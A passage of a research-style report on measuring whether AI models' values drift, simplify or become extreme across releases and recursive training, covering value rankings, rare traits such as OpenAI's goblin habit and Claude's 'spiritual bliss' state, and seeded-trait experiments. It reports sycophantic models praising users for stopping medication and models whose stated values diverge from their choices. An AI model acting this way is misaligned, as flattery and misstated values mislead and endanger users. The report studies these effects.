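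A post by Tim on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, comes closer to predicting a model's individual choices. Tim used 43,960 questions that researchers working with Anthropic had written to find disagreements among twelve models. Each question set two values against each other, and each model's answer had a score for how strongly it expressed each value. Tim fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of 3,302 values to 90% of each model's results and used it to predict the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing.

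The rankings also partly predicted behaviour in longer conversations. An automated interviewer probed four models over several turns on 20 pairs of values, and the models' behaviour matched the rankings more often than chance, though less reliably for GPT-4.1-mini. But the rankings didn't predict refusals well. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values generally didn't make it more willing to help. Tim suggests that training may have installed something like hard rules that override other values.

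These results show that some models have predictable priorities, but not that those priorities are simple. A ranking of 3,302 values has thousands of adjustable numbers, so a model with many unrelated habits could also be predictable in this way.

### What models say and what they choose

Asking a model about its values is a poor substitute for observing its choices. Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two named values mattered more. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked, but first when choosing in the dilemmas. The rank correlation between stated and chosen priorities was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the stated priorities did not reliably predict the chosen ones in either direction.

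Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a values questionnaire, then asked them to choose between actions in everyday situations taken from Reddit. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so both showed a similar gap between stated values and choices. The ten models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or more, and the average of the human choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99. Some of the agreement between models may therefore come from the options themselves rather than from convergence on one set of values, if the action written to represent benevolence was usually more sensible than the one written to represent power.

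The gap between the values a model shows in two tasks depends on how different the tasks are. Chetvergov and colleagues had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time, choose between them, and write their own. In the typical model, the value profile from the ratings correlated at 0.73 with the one from the choices, but only at 0.43 with the one from the free answers. Scorer errors probably explain part of why the second correlation is lower. Barmettler found a wider gap with political questions. Models agreed most with left-wing parties on an abstract questionnaire, but mostly with centrist parties when they voted on actual referendums.

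Thinking before answering doesn't reliably make models act on the values they state. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios, and found a mismatch even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning. A newer model may therefore explain its principles more fluently without following them more closely.

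### One short rule, two contexts

The most demanding test of systematization would be to fit a short rule to a model's choices in one context and use it, unchanged, to predict the model's choices in another. For example, researchers could fit a rule with only two weights, one for suffering and one for honesty, to the advice a model gives hospitals in English, then use it to predict the model's decisions as the moderator of a Hindi gardening forum. Both sets of cases would need varied stakes, perhaps from ladders like those of Ajayi and colleagues. They would also need different roles, since even one-sentence identities changed some survey answers in the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues.

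The rule's accuracy needs a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy of always guessing the more moderate option, which a confidently bland model would make very high. The ceiling is how well the model's own earlier answers to the new questions predict its next answers to them. The useful score is the share of the possible improvement that the rule achieves:

transfer = (rule − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

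| Invented example | Floor | Rule | Ceiling | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 55% | 61% | 75% | 30% |
| After systematization | 55% | 85% | 95% | 75% |
| After shrinkage | 51% | 52% | 55% | 25% |
| Confident blandness | 94% | 94% | 95% | 0% |

The confidently bland model would look the most principled of the four on raw accuracy, but its transfer score is zero. Shrinkage barely changes the transfer score but lowers the ceiling towards 50%, so researchers need to report both the score and the ceiling.

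They should also fit a longer rule, with a weight for each of 50 values, to the same choices. If the longer rule predicts much better in the new context, the model has stable values but not simple ones. The systematization reading predicts that the gap in accuracy between the two-weight rule and the longer one will close over successive releases, and that both will transfer better with each release. None of the studies described here has run this test on a lineage.

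## Are rare but intense dispositions growing?

Most of the tests described so far score a model's typical behaviour, so they would probably miss a trait that appears in one conversation in 10,000. Suppose researchers rate how strongly a model urges people to cut off their families, from 0 to 10. The model scores 10 in one conversation in 10,000 and 0 in all the others, so its average is 0.001. If the next release does this ten times as often, the average is still 0.01. A test of 1,000 conversations would find no cases in the old model about 90% of the time, and none in the new one about 37% of the time. But in a service with 100 million conversations a day, daily cases would rise from 10,000 to 100,000.

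A rare trait can grow in *frequency* (how often it appears), *intensity* (how strong it is when it appears), or *reach* (whether it appears outside the context where it arose). A model that sometimes urges people to cut off their families might urge more people to do so, urge them more forcefully, or start doing it in conversations about unrelated topics, such as tax returns. Studies should report the three separately, because a trait's average strength across conversations could stay the same even if the trait became rarer but stronger.

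Tail loss alone does not easily explain such growth. Since pure copying leaves a trait's expected share unchanged, the trait has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching ten times its original share. Large jumps in one generation are even less likely. If the sample contains about 100 examples of the trait, chance typically changes its share by only about 10%.

A model has thousands of rare habits, and people notice the ones that grow. Out of 1,000 habits, as many as 100 could grow tenfold by luck over a long enough chain of model generations. Growth is therefore better evidence of systematic pressure if researchers chose the habit in advance or can identify what caused the growth.

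### What a small sample can rule out

If a trait appears with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a test with no cases can't rule out rates below about 3/*n*. Finding no cases in 300 trials can't rule out rates below about 1%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no cases.

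Comparing two releases is harder. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's pre-release tests, describes "answer thrashing", in which the model repeatedly tries to write one word, writes another instead, and expresses frustration or distress. Anthropic estimates that this happened in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Claude Opus 4.6. A sample of 10,000 transcripts from each model would contain about one case from the new model and three from the old one. Samples of that size would show no decline more than a fifth of the time.

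Ordinary sampling can't distinguish between the rates of very rare traits. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if the true rate is far below 1/*n*, an estimate from *n* samples is nearly always zero, whether the rate is one in ten billion or ten billion times smaller.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by studying its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces a given behaviour if the model answers it many times. The highest elicitation probability rises predictably as they test more queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million queries will have a 1 in 100 chance, even though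 asking each of the first 1,000 once would probably not have produced the behaviour. Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

Researchers could run the same queries on every release to detect any rise in these probabilities long before the behaviour appears in an ordinary test, though the forecast assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones.

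*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a failure doesn't show how probable it is. If testers find more failures in a new release, the model may have become worse, or the testers may have become better at searching.

### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rare trait that grew across releases. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words became more common again in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

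The GPT-5.4 rise led OpenAI to the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that told ChatGPT to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate compared with the average across all responses was

66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 27

All other settings together produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so their rate was 33.3 / 97.5, or about 0.34 times the average. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as elsewhere (26.7 / 0.34). Users may account for part of this gap, since people who want a nerdy assistant may also ask more about fantasy games. The figures also count every mention, so a single response can count several times.

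OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning. It compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nobody had intended this, but the scoring system evidently rated creature metaphors as playful.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The ratio of 78 would not reveal this spread to other contexts, because a ratio stays the same when both rates double. To detect such spread, researchers have to track the rate outside the context where the behavior was rewarded.

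Fine-tuning could then reinforce the habit. When developers reuse rewarded outputs that mention goblins as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model becomes even more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did without that setting.

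OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4's rate then fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool. Such an instruction hides the habit without removing it, and a researcher who tested GPT-5.5 only through Codex might conclude that the trait had faded. Studies of rare traits should therefore also test models without the developer's instructions.

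The goblin case shows that a rare trait can grow over several releases, which counts against the idea that copying always removes rare traits. The growth was probably not chance, since it continued across releases and OpenAI traced it to a specific cause, a mistaken reward. But the goblins became more frequent and widespread, not more intense, and there is no sign that the model would give up anything to keep them. A verbal habit produced by a mistaken reward is not a value. To find out whether something more like a value lay behind the habit, researchers could test whether the model chooses a playful explanation over a more accurate one.

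The mechanism doesn't depend on the content, though. If a reward for a "sceptical" personality happened to favour distrust of doctors, that distrust could plausibly spread to ordinary conversations in the same way. It might be harder to notice, since no single word would reveal it.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

A more intense disposition appears when two copies of a model talk to each other. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of Opus 4 that were given open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They moved on to effusive gratitude, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this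 the "spiritual bliss" attractor state (an attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points) and reported that it had not intentionally trained for it.

Averages are a poor guide to how intense these conversations were. In a set of 200, one spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per conversation, but a single conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 91% of the total. Without that conversation, the average would have been about 1.4.

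Opus 4 also entered the bliss state in automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, doing so within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One of these interactions began with a plan involving darknet nodes and cryptocurrency and ended in Buddhist-sounding verse. The setting mattered a lot, however. When the copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before it turned spiritual.

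The bliss state seemed very rare in ordinary use. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of Opus 4 and found signs of extreme happiness in 1,787. The published category closest to the bliss state, joyful philosophical exchanges about consciousness, made up 3.87% of these, or about 3 in every 10,000 conversations screened (69 in total). A trait can therefore be almost universal in one setting and very rare in another.

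### Has the bliss state faded?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, reports that the model showed fewer spiritual behaviours (unprompted prayer, mantras or spiritual statements about the cosmos) than earlier models. It was also less emotive in general. Anthropic had tried to reduce flattery, which can involve emotional language, but says that some of the change was accidental.

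The Mythos Preview system card has a better comparison, because Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Anthropic counted long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji as the bliss state.

| Model | Most common topic | How conversations ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Bliss state in 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single-emoji exchanges in 57% |
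| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish in 55% |

From the 4.5 generation onwards, the bliss state appeared in none of the 200 conversations run with each model. By the 3/*n* rule, each model's true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, but even that would be a large fall from 32%. Tail loss is an unlikely explanation, because an ending that occurs in a third of conversations isn't rare in that setting. A change in training is more plausible, although Anthropic does not identify one.

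In Mythos Preview, bliss has been replaced by uncertainty about the model's moral status, which resembles blandness. The model expressed high uncertainty on this point in every one of a set of separate interviews about its circumstances. Anthropic traced such statements partly to training data about uncertainty over AI consciousness, and considers the model's attraction to the topic excessive. Hedging can evidently become an intense disposition too, at least when a model discusses itself.

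Other researchers have found the bliss state in newer models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues, whose survey results appeared earlier, had seven models hold 60-message conversations with copies of themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

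The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even though Lopez-Sola and colleagues used only five of each model's conversations in their main analysis. If the true rate were 1.5%, two or more bliss conversations out of five would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Conversation length probably doesn't explain it either, since Sonnet 4.5 reached the state early.

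The two teams used different instructions and different definitions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the models to engage "authentically" and pursue whatever emerged, which may invite reflection more than Anthropic's permission to act freely did. They also counted meditative language and a phase called "symbolic compression", in which messages shrink to repeated symbols or fragments. Because two models saying goodbye can look similar, they counted this phase only if there were signs of an earlier build-up. Anthropic put exchanges of single emoji in a separate category. The same conversation might count as bliss in one study and not in the other. Scoring both sets of transcripts with both definitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

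Nobody has published a comparable series of results for another developer's releases. The state may have grown across the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen lineages, or their earlier models may already have had it. Newer models may also have learned it from online discussion of Claude's conversations, but no one has tested this. Experiments that fine-tune a chain of models, starting from one with a bliss-like trait, can at least show whether such a trait is passed on.

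### Small leanings, extreme endings

A weak preference can produce an intense ending. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, mention that the bliss state may arise because each copy reflects its partner's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly. A spiritual tone that grows 10% with each reply will be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies, while one that shrinks 10% with each reply will fall to about 4% of its original strength. A small change between two releases could therefore eliminate the bliss state, so its loss doesn't prove that Claude's values changed much.

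Ko and Geiping also tested whether models have characteristic endings when they debate controversial topics. They had copies of the same model debate 20 topics for 20 turns and compared the final messages using embeddings. The conversations started out similar but separated by model, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places. This suggests that many models have their own attractors, most less striking than bliss.

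Their numerical evidence is weaker than it looks. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its endings and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the spread of the model's own endings. They treated values above 1 as a sign of separation. But this distance, like the between-model distances discussed earlier, includes each model's own variation, so two models with identical endings would score 2. Four of the eight models in the paper's main comparison scored below 2.

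A long conversation can affect a model's later answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues repeated their tests with finished conversations added to the prompt. The models rated the world as more good, safe, enticing and alive than before, and after conversations that had reached bliss, they moved away from belief in free will and mechanistic explanations. They also responded safely to harmful requests more often. It is unclear whether bliss caused these changes, because the conversations that reached it came mostly from different models than the ones that didn't. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, even a conversation about arithmetic made the model less likely to comply with harmful requests.

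### Forecasting which rare traits will disappear

Measuring a rare trait over many generations is slow and expensive. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) gives a way to estimate the risk of losing a rare mode by using separate single rounds of training. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, such as pictures of bags in a collection of clothing pictures.

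Their method separates luck in sampling from the way a model responds to its data. Each model trains on 128 examples, a mixture of fresh real data and its predecessor's outputs. If 5% of the examples come from the rare mode on average, the expected number is 6.4, but chance gives three or fewer about 11% of the time. The researchers calculate these probabilities exactly, then train separate models on sets with different numbers of rare examples and measure how much of the rare mode each model produces. They combine these probabilities and measurements over six generations to estimate the risk that the rare mode's core, meaning its most typical examples, will end up with less than half its original share.

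The forecasts were fixed before the full chains were run. For nine of ten kinds of simple model, the forecast risks were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, the average error was 16.4 points because its outputs kept drifting, which a check over several rounds revealed but the single rounds did not.

The image experiments also show that counting the images in a category can miss the loss of its most typical members. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers added random changes to generated images before reusing them, which made typical bags less typical and caused the classifier to label other items as bags.

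Counts of moral opinions could also mislead. Suppose an early model occasionally defends absolute pacifism, the view that violence is wrong even in self-defence. A classifier might find "pacifist" answers just as often in a later model, even though those answers say only that war should be a last resort. Researchers should therefore also count the clearest examples of a rare view separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested small models of images and points on a plane, not language models. Their forecasts also assume that later generations respond to data much as earlier ones did, and a new reward or filter would break that assumption. Similar forecasts could still provide a baseline for what copying alone would do. If a rare trait's share ended up well above that baseline, as ChatGPT's goblins probably would have, researchers would have reason to look for something in training that favoured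 it.

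## What happens when researchers train successive generations themselves?

Between one model release and the next, the training data usually gets newer, the model may change size, and the developer may change its view of how the assistant should behave. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, warned users about risks more often than Opus 4.6 did. Training on text written by earlier models could have contributed to that, but so could a deliberate decision at Anthropic, and comparing the two releases can't separate these causes.

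In a controlled chain, each model trains on its predecessor's text, as in the collapse experiments. Researchers keep the base model, prompts and settings the same throughout, so any change that isn't due to chance comes from training on earlier outputs.

Researchers also have to decide which weights each round starts from. If every round restarts from the initial weights, a habit can reach the next generation only through the text. If each round continues from the previous model's weights, the habit can also persist in those weights, and the effects of training add up.

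### Seven seeded traits

In the broadest of these experiments, researchers gave a model a trait and tracked that trait through successive generations. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits: superstitious optimism, mystical bliss, hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering agreement), cynicism about human nature, "misalignment" (such as giving reckless financial advice), and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.

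They fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of machine-written examples of one trait, then trained each later model on its predecessor's outputs. After every cycle the model answered 12 everyday questions, such as "When is the best time to start a new project?" GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. A run counts as amplification if

highest trait score from cycle 4 onwards − seeded model's score ≥ 15

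The 15-point margin is meant to exclude ordinary scoring noise. The rule is lenient because a single high score is enough. But it can't detect growth in a trait that starts above 85, because the score can't rise another 15 points.

In the simplest version, researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model each cycle to imitate its predecessor's answers. Traits mostly faded or stayed level. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed about as strong as it started, and in some runs it lasted 20 cycles without growing. Traits grew only when the samples were tiny. Superstitious optimism grew in a chain with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by cycle 6, so the growth looks like copying error.

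The growth of hopelessness looks less like chance. When Roe and colleagues repeated its amplifying runs from the same seeded model with new random seeds, it grew again in 20 of 30 attempts, while superstitious optimism did so in none of 20. Across all traits, 25.3% of such repeats amplified. The figure fell to 0.6% when they also retrained the seeded model, but this is weaker evidence about growth than it seems, because the retrained model often hadn't picked up the trait and had nothing to amplify. Whether a model picked up a trait could depend on a small change in training, as when going from 14 to 16 seed examples of hopelessness raised the trait score from just above 5 to above 40.

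Another version imitates how web text enters a model's early training. Four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters wrote free-form documents from neutral openings, and the next generation trained on those documents. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait: five amplified bliss, two misalignment and five NVIDIA pessimism. For NVIDIA pessimism, the researchers scored general caution, because they thought an opinion about one company's shares was too narrow to pass down a chain. The growing caution in those five runs is closer to blandness than to an extreme opinion.

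### When the weights carry over

Some traits did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues used DPO, a form of preference optimization. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always liked the newest version better. When each cycle also started from the latest model's weights, superstitious optimism and bliss rose across a wide range of settings, sometimes until they could rise no further. Cynicism rose moderately, and misalignment hardly at all.

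When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. It occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large set of answers per cycle, and even then the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

As an invented example, suppose a model shows a trait in 10% of its answers, and each round of preference training adds 0.8 to the trait's log-odds. A model that restarts each time gets this increase only once and ends at about 20%, while a model that keeps its weights goes to 20%, 35%, 55%, 73% and 86% over five rounds. Repeatedly adding to the log-odds can therefore make a minority trait dominant, whereas the sharpening in the earlier toy model multiplies log-odds and would make a 10% trait rarer.

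The traits grew only when the weights carried over from cycle to cycle and the training signal rewarded being different from an older model. The older model didn't have to be the initial one, since traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back. A chain that carried over its weights but trained continuously on its own documents showed no amplification.

The same mechanism could make a model's values either bland or simple and extreme. Roe and colleagues say human raters might reward exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging without anyone intending it. If raters kept preferring the more hedged of two answers, each update could make the model blander.

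In practice, a developer selects which outputs to train on, and the public selects which ones to share. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) proves that no repeated selection of the kind it models can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and make the result independent of where the chain started.

### Why extreme is not the same as systematized

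When traits grew through imitation or document training, the models also became less coherent. In one run, the score for superstitious optimism came close to the maximum, but by then the answers were mostly rows of lucky emoji. The preference-trained models remained more readable. Their sentences became very short by cycle 4 (one bliss model comforted a user with "You aren't the storm. You're the shore."), but their coherence scores usually stayed fairly high.

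As superstitious optimism grew, the average number of plausible next tokens rose, so these models were not simply repeating one answer. The average fell only in runs where coherence also failed badly.

A model that answers every question with a four-leaf clover is simple and extreme in a sense, but it has no values to weigh against each other. Its rows of emoji can't show whether it responds to stakes and chooses consistently, as the systematization reading predicts. When a model scores high on a trait, researchers therefore also need to check that it can still understand and answer a dilemma.

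The sycophantic models are harder to classify because they stayed fluent. They praised users for stopping their medication or maxing out all their credit cards. This praise could come from a single strong value, such as pleasing the user, or from a fixed template that ignores the facts. It would help to ask the models about increasingly dangerous plans and about plans the user already regrets.

Chains without training avoid the breakdown. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Each model could test its new prompt and decide when to stop. This resembles the route to systematization in which a model reflects on its goals, except that the weights don't change.

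Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts, even in a GPT-4o run that lasted 101 rounds. Both Claude models declared themselves finished in all their runs, but GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. In the 101-round run, it kept adding material, such as frameworks for calming a crisis, instead of reducing its instructions to a few principles. This is weak evidence against the idea that reflection simplifies values, since the prompts show only what a model says it values.

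### Rules and exceptions

Guo and colleagues, who treat model collapse as a form of cultural evolution, found that language models' grammar became simpler over successive generations. They trained ten generations of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, starting from the base model each time and training it on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. They ran every condition with five random seeds.

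Both the spread and the average changed. In the Llama chain, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of their original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared first. Meanwhile, the share of regular word forms in English rose from 62% to 87%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

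If moral exceptions behave like irregular verbs, a model could keep "do not lie" and lose a rarely used exception for protecting someone from violence. Its values would become simpler and more rigid without any reflection. This is only an analogy, since the experiment did not measure values.

The score for how systematically sentence forms match their meanings rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Researchers would have reported growing structure if they had stopped after three generations, and would have missed that early growth if they had compared only the first generation with the last.

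A filter prevented the fall. When another model kept the 70% of passages that did best on tests of comprehension, consistency and summarization, the score was still 0.48 after ten generations. When a random 70% was kept, it was 0.33. As in the experiment with made-up words for moving shapes, structure lasted only when something selected for usefulness. The researchers also started a chain from perfectly regular text to check whether the early rise was just the removal of noise. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak evidence that anything besides noise removal caused the rise.

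### Stereotypes and political leanings

Two other experiments measured something closer to a value. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 real biographies from 28 occupations. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. At each stage, they asked it to identify people's occupations and compared how well it did on men's and women's biographies. They combined the differences into a single gap score.

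The gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4, with a peak of 20.4, when each synthetic biography continued the opening of a real one and the weights carried over from one round to the next. When each round restarted, the gap ended at 17.9. The occupations also diverged, as the model became relatively better at recognizing female nurses and male professors. The variety of its vocabulary changed little, so measuring variety alone would not have revealed these changes.

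Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities fail. The first round fits this, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the score on the academic exam MMLU barely changed. But the gap also jumped from 14.2 to 18.3 between two rounds of the restarted chain, so a rise in a single round is weak evidence. By the fifth round, the model with carried-over weights had lost more than half of its lead over guessing on MMLU.

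They also conclude that carrying over the weights makes the bias worse. That holds for biographies with real openings but not for those the model wrote after seeing three examples, where the gap ended at 13.5 with carried-over weights and 18.9 with restarts. However, the model with carried-over weights had fallen to about the level of guessing on MMLU, so its smaller gap may only reflect a general breakdown.

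Wang's GPT-2 experiment, mentioned earlier, began with 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. After the model trained on these, an automatic classifier rated 53.7% of its articles as right-leaning. That share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth of ten synthetic generations. The centre share stayed near 35%, so left-leaning articles must have almost disappeared, and the model's output became both more right-leaning on average and less varied.

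Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round reversed the trend, and 41.9% of articles in the tenth generation were right-leaning. In a second chain, which started from centre articles only, the same remedy prevented the loss of text quality, but the share of centre articles still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The retained real articles were also from the centre, so they couldn't restore balance. Repeated training therefore strengthened a partisan lean in the first chain and moderation in the second.

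The model always wrote its most probable continuation, as it would at a temperature of zero, and this setting itself sharpens the output. Some of the growth may therefore come from the setting rather than from training on earlier outputs. The classifier may also be unreliable on damaged text. It labelled one early synthetic article as centre-leaning with 99.6% confidence, although the article was mostly repeated sentences.

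Wang argues that bias and collapse have separate causes because few neurons were linked to both. Of the model's 9,216 neurons, changes in 3,243 tracked bias and changes in 1,033 tracked text quality, with 389 neurons in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate causes but doesn't show that the groups are more separate than chance would make them.

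| Chain | What passes to the next round | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded traits, imitation | Text only, in most runs | Mostly level or falling | Not compared across traits |
| Seeded traits, preference training with restarts | Text only | Mostly level | Not compared across traits |
| Seeded traits, preference training without restarts | Text and weights | Rises, most for optimism and bliss | Choice of next words widens, then narrows if the text breaks down |
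| Grammar | Text only | More regular | Rare constructions lose most of their variety |
| Biographies with real openings, restarts | Text only | Gender gap rises from 13.2 to 17.9 | Gap varies a lot between rounds |
| Biographies with real openings, no restarts | Text and weights | Gender gap rises from 13.2 to 19.4 | Occupations move apart, vocabulary changes little |
| News, balanced start | Text, with successive fine-tuning | Moves right | Narrows as the left disappears |
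| News, centre start | Text, with successive fine-tuning | Moves further towards the centre | Narrows |

Text alone was enough to change grammar and stereotypes, so restarting evidently doesn't guarantee stability. None of these experiments measured how firmly the models choose between competing values, how their choices change with the stakes, or how many dimensions those choices have.

### Calibrating the measurements

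Nobody knows how often the measurements in this report would correctly distinguish bland values from simple, extreme ones, because nobody knows how values really changed across commercial releases. Researchers could also use controlled chains to find out, by training successive generations of models whose values change in a known way and checking the measurements against those changes.

Researchers could start by measuring an open model's choices in several thousand dilemmas and estimating how much weight it gives to each value. For a shrinking line, they would multiply all of the model's log-odds by 0.8 in each round, write training answers in the new proportions, and fine-tune a fresh copy on them. For a sharpening line, they would multiply the part from one value by 1.25 and the rest by 0.8. After five rounds, a 70% preference would fall to 57% in the shrinking line. In the sharpening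 line, it would rise to 93% if it depended only on the favoured value.

The models may not learn exactly these proportions, because Liu and colleagues found that models amplify majority opinions even when general task data dilutes the opinions. Researchers would have to measure each model after training, using questions that appear in neither the training data nor the battery of tests, and adjust the next round. Otherwise they might label a line "sharpening" when it had only memorized some answers.

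The experiment needs three more kinds of line. One would always learn to prefer the moderate option, to imitate confident blandness. A second would copy its own answers unchanged, to show what drift looks like. A third would become extreme and incoherent, like the emoji model, to check that the battery classifies a broken model as broken.

Chance can make the answer key wrong, so researchers need several chains of each kind. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, trained eight models for five generations on a shared pool of each other's text. They ran the same set-up twice and used the distance between the two runs as a noise floor. Their results also show why the battery needs testing. The distance between the eight models fell from 101 to 21 (in thousandths of a unit) when measured with one embedding model, but stayed about the same when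 measured with another.

*Break Step* (2026) reports that reusing the same random draws in every generation made models lose diversity quickly, while fresh draws preserved it in all seven affected models. A researcher who fixed the random seed to make the experiment repeatable could therefore accidentally cause diversity to fall across generations.

A trait may also remain in a model that no longer shows it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a trait through ten generations using data that never mentioned it. The share of answers showing it fell from 100% to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% by the tenth generation. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation model didn't show the trait at all. But when the researchers added that model's internal shift to the untreated base model, the trait appeared there even without the prompt. A behavioural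 battery would show the trait fading, so the answer key should specify whether it refers to behaviour or to the model's internal state.

A second team would then receive the models under random codes, knowing the order of the generations but not how anyone had trained them. It would run the whole battery and use predictions written down in advance to classify each line as shrinkage, sharpening, confident blandness or copying. If 12 lines were each assigned at random to one of these four conditions, guessing would get three right on average, and seven or more only about 1.4% of the time. If the team repeatedly mistook confidently bland lines for sharpened ones, the battery would be relying too much on decisiveness.

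Real releases may change much less than these lines, so the test should include weaker doses. If each round multiplied the log-odds by 0.95, a 70% preference would still be 66% after five rounds. Plotting the success rate against the dose would show the smallest change the battery can reliably detect.

No published study appears to have done this. Roe and colleagues have model lines in which a trait is known to grow, and Liu and colleagues have models trained on known mixtures of opinion, but neither team had blind testers run a full set of value measurements on its models. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since Roe and colleagues scored more than 1,000 models. A measurement that works on small laboratory models might not work on commercial releases, in which some values may shrink while others sharpen. But if a measurement can't detect shrinking in a line trained so that its values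 shrink, its results should not count as evidence about whether commercial models are becoming bland.
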